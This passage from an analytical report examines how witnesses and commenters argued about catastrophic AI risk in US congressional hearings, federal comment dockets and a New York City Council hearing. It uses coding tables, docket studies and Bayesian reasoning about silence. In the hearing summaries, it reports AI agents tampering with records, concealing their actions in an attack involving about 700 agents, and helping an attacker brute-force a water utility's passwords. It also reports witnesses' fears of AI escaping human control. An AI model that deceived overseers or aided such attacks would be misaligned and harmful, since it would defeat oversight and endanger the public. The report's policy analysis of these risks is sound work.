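Kokotajlo's third step is the best supported, since agents had already tampered with records and Hobbhahn gave separate evidence that their reasoning was becoming harder to read. The date in the first step is Kokotajlo's own guess, which his short oral statement doesn't explain. He also says little about how the final stage would lead to catastrophe, although he calls it a "recipe for disaster" and fears that people may not notice until it is too late.

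He asked Congress for more transparency and a slower race. He said OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to about 10 percent and using the rest for customers and safety research.

Gaudette, who works on the security of industrial systems, was more restrained. He said AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attackers, but wasn't necessarily inventing new ways to attack these systems. In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had directed an attacker towards a water utility's control network and tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

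Gaudette's example supports the second premise, added danger, but also shows that an ordinary precaution can work. But he said that many smaller American utilities don't have enough staff or money to monitor their networks. He discussed these premises without predicting a catastrophe, so his testimony is neither an affirmation nor a dispute.

### Pauses and liability

Senators who were wary of strict rules mostly talked about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." She also acknowledged the fears about AI and wanted stronger safeguards. Gary Peters, a Democrat, saw the country as caught between the danger of AI and the risk of falling behind. Neither called the danger speculative in the reported exchanges.

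Gallego doubted that Beijing, which tightly restricts the internet, would allow rogue agents to operate freely in its economy. This is a fair objection to the idea that China would accept no limits on AI. But a government could control how companies use AI at home and still try to build the most capable systems, which was Ernst's worry.

Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and wanted to discuss holding companies accountable instead of "all of this talk about the end of the world", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He planned a bill to make companies liable for agents they had designed recklessly. He also rejected AI executives' requests for an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules.

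Liability could make companies more careful before an accident, as Hawley predicted. It is less suited to the worst outcomes, because a company can't compensate for damage far beyond its assets, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Ohm said negligence and consumer protection laws might already cover some attacks by AI agents, but many criminal laws require proof of intent, a test written for people. He wanted Congress to consider strict liability, which would make developers pay for certain harms even if they hadn't been careless.

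No AI company testified. Hawley said that Altman had declined his invitation. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

### Statements outside the hearing room

People also argued about AI risk in settings where they did not have to answer questions or file evidence. In September 2026 President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" on social media, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Unless he gave a reason elsewhere in the post, he dismissed the fears without an argument. House Speaker Mike Johnson instead warned that curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead, according to Digital Journal's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026).

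OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in March 2025. But by September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was calling publicly, though not under oath, for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation", as quoted in Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

Other discussions left no public record. Trump and Johnson met privately with AI executives the day before Hawley's hearing, and the White House then announced that the executives had signed safety commitments. If anyone in that meeting or in OpenAI's private talks with Congress gave detailed reasons for doubting the danger, a count of testimony would not include them.

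*Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that House Democrats wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but that the decision was Johnson's. Ten representatives from both parties later asked House leaders to act on what they called "warning shots", just before the House began a recess that would last through the November elections. The recess limited the chances for House hearings that autumn, so a lack of hearings wouldn't be good evidence of indifference.

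Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal hosted a September event about surveillance and other present harms. She held it as co-chair of a caucus, not of a committee. According to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*, she mentioned researchers' and executives' warnings of extinction to show why the event was timely, so she was not arguing that present harms deserve attention instead of extinction risk.

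### The New York City Council hearing

The council got AI companies to answer questions under oath, which Hawley had failed to do. Speaker Julie Menin said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to take part only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Meta also sent a representative, but SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not, despite a subpoena.

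Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know the figure, but that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable", as quoted in KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). She thought companies should train a model only if they can make an extremely strong case that it will stay under human control.

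Dwyer was not estimating the risk at any of those percentages, but she accepted that even a small chance would justify caution, so arguing only that catastrophe is unlikely would do little to rebut her. She also said that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026).

Google's Alice Friend said that science couldn't yet support precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks, but she did not claim that the risk was low. She supported a comprehensive federal framework and said that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". The problem of intent that Ohm had described to senators applies to that last statement.

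Logan Graham of Anthropic said his company publishes estimates of how likely certain threats are, while Meta's Shane Cahill said he did not want to be imprecise. Menin concluded that none of the four could quantify the risk of something "cataclysmic".

Three former employees of AI companies also testified. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September, thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control" on the current path and said this could lead to extinction. He wanted a slowdown and doubted that a "kill switch", one of the ideas before the council, would be enough in the long run, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Kokotajlo again called for transparency and a slower pace.

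Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, answered the competitiveness argument more directly than anyone in the Senate had. When Menin asked how to weigh the race with China, Turner said American companies could well be building an adversary themselves, an AI that doesn't share human aims and might one day be more powerful than China. If Turner is right, winning the race would not make the country safe. Ernst's point would still apply to a pause by the United States alone, since a Chinese system could escape control too.

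New York's elected public advocate, Jumaane Williams, asked the companies which guardrail they would resist most strongly and why. A press release from the NYC Public Advocate (2026) includes the question but no answers. The question was useful because it asked for an objection and the reason for it without assuming that the reason would be about danger.

### Whether the incidents changed the argument

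The table codes passages from the hearings, using full statements where possible and press reports otherwise.

| Witness | Hearing | Premises addressed | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Senate, May 2025 | Capability | Cost, competitiveness |
| Thierer | House, May 2025 | None | Cost, jurisdiction |
| Clark | House, June 2025 | Capability | Raised safety without specifying a catastrophe |
| Meserole | House, June 2026 | Added danger, route to harm | None |
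| Painter | Senate, September 2026 | Route to harm, weak safeguards | None |
| Hobbhahn | Senate, September 2026 | Capability, route to harm, weak safeguards | Possibly affirmation |
| Kokotajlo | Senate, September 2026 | Capability, route to harm, weak safeguards | Affirmation |
| Gaudette | Senate, September 2026 | Added danger, weak safeguards | None |
| Coxon | New York, October 2026 | Route to harm, weak safeguards, severity | Affirmation |
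| Turner | New York, October 2026 | Capability, route to harm | Affirmation |
| Dwyer | New York, October 2026 | Weak safeguards | Possibly affirmation |
| Friend | New York, October 2026 | None clearly | Jurisdiction; raised the subject without a clear position |

After the Hugging Face attack, Painter and Gaudette supplied evidence about particular premises rather than just repeating that AI is dangerous. In the reported passages, neither made a claim about extinction. Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn used evidence about real systems, whereas Bengio and Russell had relied mainly on theory in July 2023. The testimony engaged more directly with the third and fourth premises.

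However, the increase was all on one side. No witness in the table gave reasons to reject a premise, before or after the attack. Opponents of strict rules were already arguing about China and state laws in May 2025, so they didn't clearly shift from calling the risk speculative to arguing about China. The dismissal without reasons came from Trump, outside the hearings.

After the attack but before Hawley's hearing, Coxon resigned and AI executives called for slower development. Hawley titled the hearing "Rogue AI". Two of his five witnesses ran organisations that test AI for dangerous behaviour, and a third had resigned from OpenAI over its conduct. No comparable incident preceded the Senate's 2023 forum, which included two reasoned disputes because its hosts had invited Ng and Martin Casado. Neither man testified at Hawley's hearing, so it doesn't show whether the attack on a company by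 700 agents had changed their minds.

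## What the cases share, where they differ and what silence shows

Only three statements in the case tables directly dispute catastrophic risk: those Andrew Ng and Martin Casado gave senators in December 2023, and Alliance for the Future's response to the White House in March 2025. Arguments about cost, competition with China and who should regulate are far more common. Opponents of AI rules may have relied on these arguments because they had no good answer to fears of catastrophe. But officials had often asked them about other things, and businesses may argue this way about every kind of rule.

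### The case tables side by side

The table below counts the entries in each case table. It leaves out codes marked "possibly" or "probably". One entry can count in several columns. The last row includes four witnesses from the New York City hearing.

| Proceeding | Did officials ask about catastrophe? | Full record | Entries coded | Direct dispute | Affirmation | Cost, competitiveness or jurisdiction |
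|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accountability RFI, 2023 | No | About 1,447 comments | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Oversight of AI hearings, 2023–2024 | Some senators did | 21 witnesses | 7 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Senate forum, December 2023 | Yes | 16 statements | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Open-weight RFI, 2024 | Only about severe risks in general | 326 comments | 16 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Proposed reporting rule, 2024 | No, but they cited AI-made weapons | Unconfirmed | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
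| AI Action Plan RFI, 2025 | No | 10,068 comments | 20 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Deregulation RFI, 2025 | No | Unconfirmed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hearings, 2025–2026 | At some hearings | Unconfirmed | 12 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Like the counts in the separate case tables, these can't be turned into rates. Adding up the columns would count some organisations, such as R Street and OpenAI, more than once.

Silence is especially hard to compare because many entries cover only passages from a document. The case tables therefore record it only five times, all in comments on the 2024 reporting proposal, and can't show how common it was.

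Whether a comment or testimony disputes the danger may depend on the type of author. The three who disputed it were two investors and an advocacy group, none of whom was developing the largest AI models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all described dangers from advanced AI in their own safety work, so flatly denying the danger would be awkward for them. The trade associations had fewer such statements to contradict, but they didn't clearly dispute the danger in the coded entries either.

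Only one of the proceedings was about a proposed rule, which is too little evidence to compare legal forms. The agency's duty to reply should have encouraged opponents to explain any doubts about the danger, but none of the ten coded commenters did so. Most of the critics wanted changes they could justify by cost or confidentiality alone.

The disputes came in 2023 and 2025, and the affirmations ran from 2023 to 2026. The change of administration in January 2025 changed what agencies asked about, so it is hard to tell whether any later shift in the arguments came from the passage of time or from the new questions.

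### Whether commenters answer what they are asked

One way to isolate the effect of the question is to follow the same author across proceedings. Three authors who are not mainly concerned with preventing catastrophe appear both in proceedings where officials had raised catastrophe and in proceedings where they hadn't.

| Author | When officials asked about catastrophe | When they did not |
|---|---|---|
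| Andreessen Horowitz | December 2023: Casado gave reasons to doubt the danger | March 2025: the firm's summary mentioned "speculative fear" without a reason |
| OpenAI | December 2023: Aleksander Mądry called it imperative to take the risk seriously. October 2026: Morgan Dwyer called even a 1 percent chance unacceptable | March 2025: the company wrote mostly about state laws, China and cost |
| Hodan Omaar, think-tank analyst | December 2023: she compared the fear to a false alarm about a particle collider but accepted a need to prepare | October 2024: she wrote about reporting thresholds and did not mention catastrophe |

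All three discussed the danger more directly when it was on the agenda. OpenAI's case is the most useful because the company returned to the subject in 2026, so a steady drift away from it can't explain the pattern. The comparison is still small. Different people spoke for OpenAI each time, and the officials they addressed had also changed.

The explanation works less well for organisations that exist partly to prevent an AI catastrophe. The White House had asked about American dominance, but in March 2025 Anthropic and MIRI both raised the danger of catastrophe, and Alliance for the Future disputed it unprompted. The question asked seems to influence organisations with other priorities more than those that already care about the subject.

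*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, allows a rough test across all kinds of regulation. It covers 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. The researchers used language models to extract 13.6 million claims and label each with its main concern, such as cost, law or safety. They then used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how differently two types of commenter, such as businesses and unions, divided their claims among these concerns. The measure is 0 when two groups divide their claims in identical proportions, and higher when their proportions overlap less.

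The average divergence was 0.18 between groups commenting in the same docket and 0.42 between groups in different dockets. Spangher and colleagues conclude that roughly half the difference reflects the groups' own perspectives rather than the topic. The docket also matters, since groups with opposing interests resemble each other much more when they respond to the same notice.

This supports the idea that commenters answer what officials ask, but it probably overstates the effect of wording. Two dockets may differ because one is about fishing limits and the other is about aircraft parts, whereas the AI dockets share a broad topic and differ mainly in their questions. Some groups had as few as five claims in a docket, and samples that small can differ by chance. A better test would compare one type of commenter across several dockets on the same technology.

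### How industry argues about other rules

If businesses write mostly about cost when the subject is medicines or aircraft, it is much less surprising that they do the same for AI. Spangher and colleagues provide this baseline for comparison. The table shows the percentage of each group's claims that their model assigned to each of four concerns. The remaining claims were about subjects such as health, fairness and the environment.

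| Type of commenter | Cost | Law | Science and technology | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 63.0 | 6.3 | 14.7 | 2.0 |
| Law firms | 12.8 | 67.4 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Labour unions | 30.4 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 38.9 |
| Advocacy groups | 10.0 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Individuals | 7.1 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

The data include rules from agencies that oversee aircraft, medicines and workplaces, where nobody doubts that people can die. An airline that objects to the cost of a new inspection may think the planes are already safe enough, or it may accept that the danger is real and want a cheaper inspection. Its objection doesn't show that it has no answer on safety. An AI company's complaint about reporting costs is equally ambiguous.

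Businesses have practical reasons to argue this way. Spangher and colleagues cite the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's theory that companies and law firms frame their comments in terms agencies have to address. A presidential order requires agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, and courts expect them to deal with legal objections. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations, and a company can produce data on its staff hours much more easily than on the probability of human extinction.

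Industry's preference for changing rules over rejecting them is also common. In a subset of 558 dockets, 43.8 percent of commenters' claims asked for a change to the proposal and 30.4 percent opposed it. These percentages cover all types of commenter, so they aren't a precise benchmark for the trade associations. Most critics of the AI reporting proposal also asked for changes.

The baseline has no category for people who deny a danger, so a claim that a chemical is harmless could end up under science, health or safety. Spangher and colleagues also concentrated on what commenters wanted a rule to require. They left for future work the comments that challenge the reasoning behind a rule, such as those that answer one scientific finding with another. Comments that directly dispute catastrophic risk are of this kind.

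Their results therefore show that cost arguments are normal for industry, but there is still no figure for how often industry disputes a danger. If chemical companies deny that a substance is toxic in half of their comments on chemical rules, opponents of AI rules would look unusually reluctant to discuss danger. If chemical companies do so in 2 percent of comments, the AI record would look ordinary.

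The labels had only a light check. The main text describes a human review of 50 labels for each of eleven steps, but the appendix reports about ten per step, reviewed by one person who could see the model's answer. That person agreed with nine of the ten labels for a comment's main concern, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56 percent to nearly 100 percent. Still, random mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between industry's 63 percent on cost and individuals' 7 percent.

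Hearings need a separate baseline because *DOCKET* covers only written comments. Leach cites Ari Waldman's finding that in more than fifteen hearings before the Senate Commerce Committee between 2015 and 2020, technology executives described privacy as a matter of users' control every time. Technology executives were therefore used to repeating a favoured argument to Congress before anyone asked them about extinction.

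### Sources cited and the quality of an argument

Opponents who do discuss danger could still support their claims badly, and counting their sources might seem a simple way to check. Tran and colleagues counted citations in 2,664 substantive comments from 40 federal AI dockets, although they list only 26 dockets for one of their statistical models. They compared each type of commenter with businesses, adjusting for comment length.

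| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times as many |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times as many |
| Individuals | 0.62 times as many |

Preprints, papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed, made up 41.9 percent of the citations to research. The share didn't differ reliably between types of commenter once the researchers accounted for comment length and differences between organisations. Of the 921 distinct preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication.

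These results show that businesses offered officials fewer sources to check, but not that their arguments were worse. Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their citations, so a study cited to refute it counts as much as one the commenter relies on. A paper about discrimination in hiring also counts as much as one about biological weapons, though only the second has much to do with catastrophic risk.

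The main weakness of Ng's estimate of extinction risk was that he gave little support for the probabilities he multiplied. Ten references on other subjects would have raised his citation count without fixing this. A reference would have been more useful for Casado's claim that researchers had "solved" the problem of explaining AI models, because senators could have checked which advance he meant, but it would not have made the claim more accurate.

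Some citations also add little independent evidence. Of the 779 commenters in the analysis of self-citation, 55.8 percent cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 made more than half of all self-citations. An organisation may be the best source on its own experiments, but repeated references to its own reports don't independently confirm its claims.

Tran and colleagues go beyond their data when they describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", meaning experts who broaden the choices open to officials. A group could cite a hundred varied sources solely to argue for a ban, and their data wouldn't show it.

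Their results for trade associations are more useful for understanding silence. Associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses, which the researchers think suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to the groups that represent them. A company might therefore omit a subject because it expects its association to cover it. This only partly explains the silence about catastrophic risk, since three trade associations did not mention it in the reporting docket either.

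### Consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia

How a government asks for comments also affects who responds. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared NTIA's open-weight inquiry with AI consultations in Australia and Colombia.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to comment | About a month | About nine weeks | Nine days |
| Submissions | 326 | 510, of which 447 are public | 73 |
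| Individuals | 74% | 36% of public submissions | 1% |
| Business | 12% | 30% of public submissions | 25% |
| Largest group | Individuals | Individuals | Academia, 58% |

The Colombian figures are not fully comparable because the government asked people about their sector on a form that made it hard to tell whether they wrote for an organisation. Even so, the mix of authors varies so much between countries that a percentage from one is a poor guide to the others. If companies dispute catastrophic risk more often than private citizens do, a country where companies submit a larger share of the comments will appear more sceptical, even if each group holds the same views everywhere.

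Most participants in NTIA's inquiry left questions unanswered, as did some in Colombia and Australia. Skipping a question is therefore common in consultations and does not indicate trouble with that subject.

The public record in Australia is also incomplete. The government kept 63 submissions confidential, and it held roundtables and a town hall with about 550 places filled. Aaronson and Moreno couldn't verify who took part. If someone argued at one of these events that AI would never escape human control, that argument would not appear in a count of the public submissions.

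The paper doesn't classify arguments about risk, so it can't show whether Australian or Colombian companies were more willing than American ones to dispute claims of catastrophe. It is mainly about whether governments listened, and it concludes that none of the three was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, where, by the paper's own account, officials linked public concerns to specific measures, including a temporary group of expert advisers.

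### When silence reveals bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that people can infer bad news from someone's silence if disclosure is free and they can check what is disclosed.

Suppose ten people are selling cars worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000. Each has a reliable inspection report and can show it at no cost. Buyers know this but can't otherwise tell what a car is worth. If nobody shows a report, buyers will offer the average value, $5,500. Every seller whose car is worth $6,000 or more will then show the report to get a better price.

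The cars without reports are now worth $3,000 on average, so the owners of the $4,000 and $5,000 cars show theirs. That lowers the average to $2,000, so the owner of the $3,000 car does the same, and then the owner of the $2,000 car does too. Only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain from disclosure, so buyers can infer that a seller who stays silent has the worst car.

If comments on AI worked like this, every opponent with a good rebuttal would file it, and silence would show that an opponent had none. Several of the theory's conditions fail here:

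- **Space is limited.** Forum statements and oral testimony had length limits. Even where a comment can be any length, a section on extinction may distract officials from the request the company cares about most.
- **The reader may already agree.** Car buyers punish silence by offering less. In March 2025 the White House had no reason to penalise a company for failing to rebut a fear that the administration wasn't acting on.
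- **A rebuttal can contradict the company's own statements.** OpenAI's chief executive had signed the statement on extinction. If the company's staff later found a convincing reason to think the danger was small, filing it would have invited questions about why he had signed.
- **Officials can't easily check a rebuttal.** An inspection report settles what a car is worth, but nobody can inspect an AI system that doesn't exist yet. An opponent with a poor argument can therefore make it sound respectable, which reduces the reward for having a good one.

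The theory also assumes that the audience knows every seller has a report. A trade association's lawyer may never have studied the argument for catastrophic risk. If so, the lawyer has no rebuttal to offer and isn't hiding a failed attempt at one.

### How far silence should move a belief

A calculation using only invented numbers shows how much these failures matter. Anyone who doesn't dispute the risk counts as silent, including people who mention it without taking a position.

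Suppose a reader starts out 50 percent confident that opponents have a good rebuttal. In a docket that doesn't ask about catastrophe, 15 percent of commenters with a good rebuttal would state it. Another 5 percent would dispute the risk even without a good rebuttal. Silence would then come from 85 percent of commenters if a good rebuttal exists and from 95 percent if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the reader's confidence after one silent comment should be:

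(0.50 × 0.85) ÷ (0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 47 percent

The silence has barely changed anything, because almost everyone would have been silent either way. Now suppose an official asks directly whether the danger is real. If 80 percent of those with a good rebuttal would give it, and 20 percent of those without one would dispute the risk anyway, confidence falls much further:

(0.50 × 0.20) ÷ (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 20 percent

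The table adds an intermediate case, in which a proposed rule gives opponents some incentive to explain their doubts.

| Setting (all figures invented) | Dispute the risk if they have a good rebuttal | Dispute it if they have none | Confidence after silence | Confidence after a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request that doesn't mention catastrophe | 15% | 5% | 47% | 75% |
| Proposed rule based partly on the danger | 40% | 10% | 40% | 80% |
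| Direct question | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

The last column shows that a stated dispute can be informative even where silence isn't. But a reader who can read the dispute should judge its reasons rather than rely on the fact that someone raised it.

If ten commenters in the first setting stayed silent independently, confidence would fall to about 25 percent. But commenters on AI rules answer the same questions, address the same officials and may share lawyers or trade associations, so their silences are not independent. If one decision about strategy explains all ten silences, together they provide little more evidence than one would. Two independent failures to answer a direct question would reduce confidence further, to about 6 percent.

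The four companies at the New York City Council hearing came close to facing such a question, and none disputed the danger. But Speaker Julie Menin had asked them for a number, not whether the danger was real, and at least three of them could not have dismissed the danger without contradicting their own safety work. The 80 percent figure would therefore be too high for them. At the Senate forum, Ng and Casado had fewer such constraints, and both gave their reasons.

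Language models can't reliably show what silent commenters would have written. When Spangher and colleagues asked models to comment on real proposals, only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched something a person had argued. One model opposed the proposal in 5.1 percent of its claims, compared with 30.4 percent of people's, so it would probably underestimate how many silent commenters had objections.

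### Rebuttals published elsewhere

Sources outside the dockets make it easier to find out whether opponents have a rebuttal. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the case made by Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz. He argues that claims of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable, and that they contradict themselves by imagining AI capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. These are reasons to reject the danger, so although the firm's 2025 summary mentioned "speculative fear" without explaining it, this does not show that the firm lacked a rebuttal.

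These reasons can be disputed. Stuart Russell's comparison with King Midas answers the charge of contradiction, because a system could be extremely good at pursuing an objective that its developers had chosen badly. Parts of the argument can also be tested, since investigators of the Hugging Face attack could establish that AI agents had concealed what they were doing.

Philosophers have written more detailed rebuttals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of the argument that AI systems with many different goals would seek power to achieve them. The paper calls this one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI, and notes that the other, about AI rapidly improving itself, has also faced challenges. Refuting the power-seeking argument would weaken the third premise, the route to harm, but would not address the fear that terrorists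 could use AI to make a weapon.

The paper appeared in June 2026, after all the comment periods had closed, so we can't infer anything from its absence from the dockets. A witness could have used it at Senator Josh Hawley's hearing that September, but the reported testimony came mainly from people worried about AI.

### The same test for people who affirm the risk

People who fear catastrophe also choose arguments to suit their readers, as MIRI and ControlAI did when they wrote to the White House. Encode Justice supported the reporting rule without describing a catastrophe, but this does not show that it had no case for the danger. For the same reason, a trade association's silence in that docket does not show that it had no rebuttal.

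Affirmations can be as uninformative as silence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 percent of groups founded to prevent an AI catastrophe would affirm the danger if the evidence for it were good, and 80 percent would if it were poor. One affirmation would raise a reader's confidence that the evidence is good from 50 percent to only 53 percent. An affirmation from a company that sells AI might be stronger evidence, because it could invite regulation of its own products. But Ng suspected large companies of wanting that regulation to keep out competitors, and if he was right, their affirmations would be less informative too.

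Supporters of regulation also left things out. At the Senate forum, those who affirmed the danger did not make the comparison between chatbots and the internet that Alexander Titus wanted. Like the opponents' silence, this omission would be much more revealing if someone had asked them directly for the comparison.
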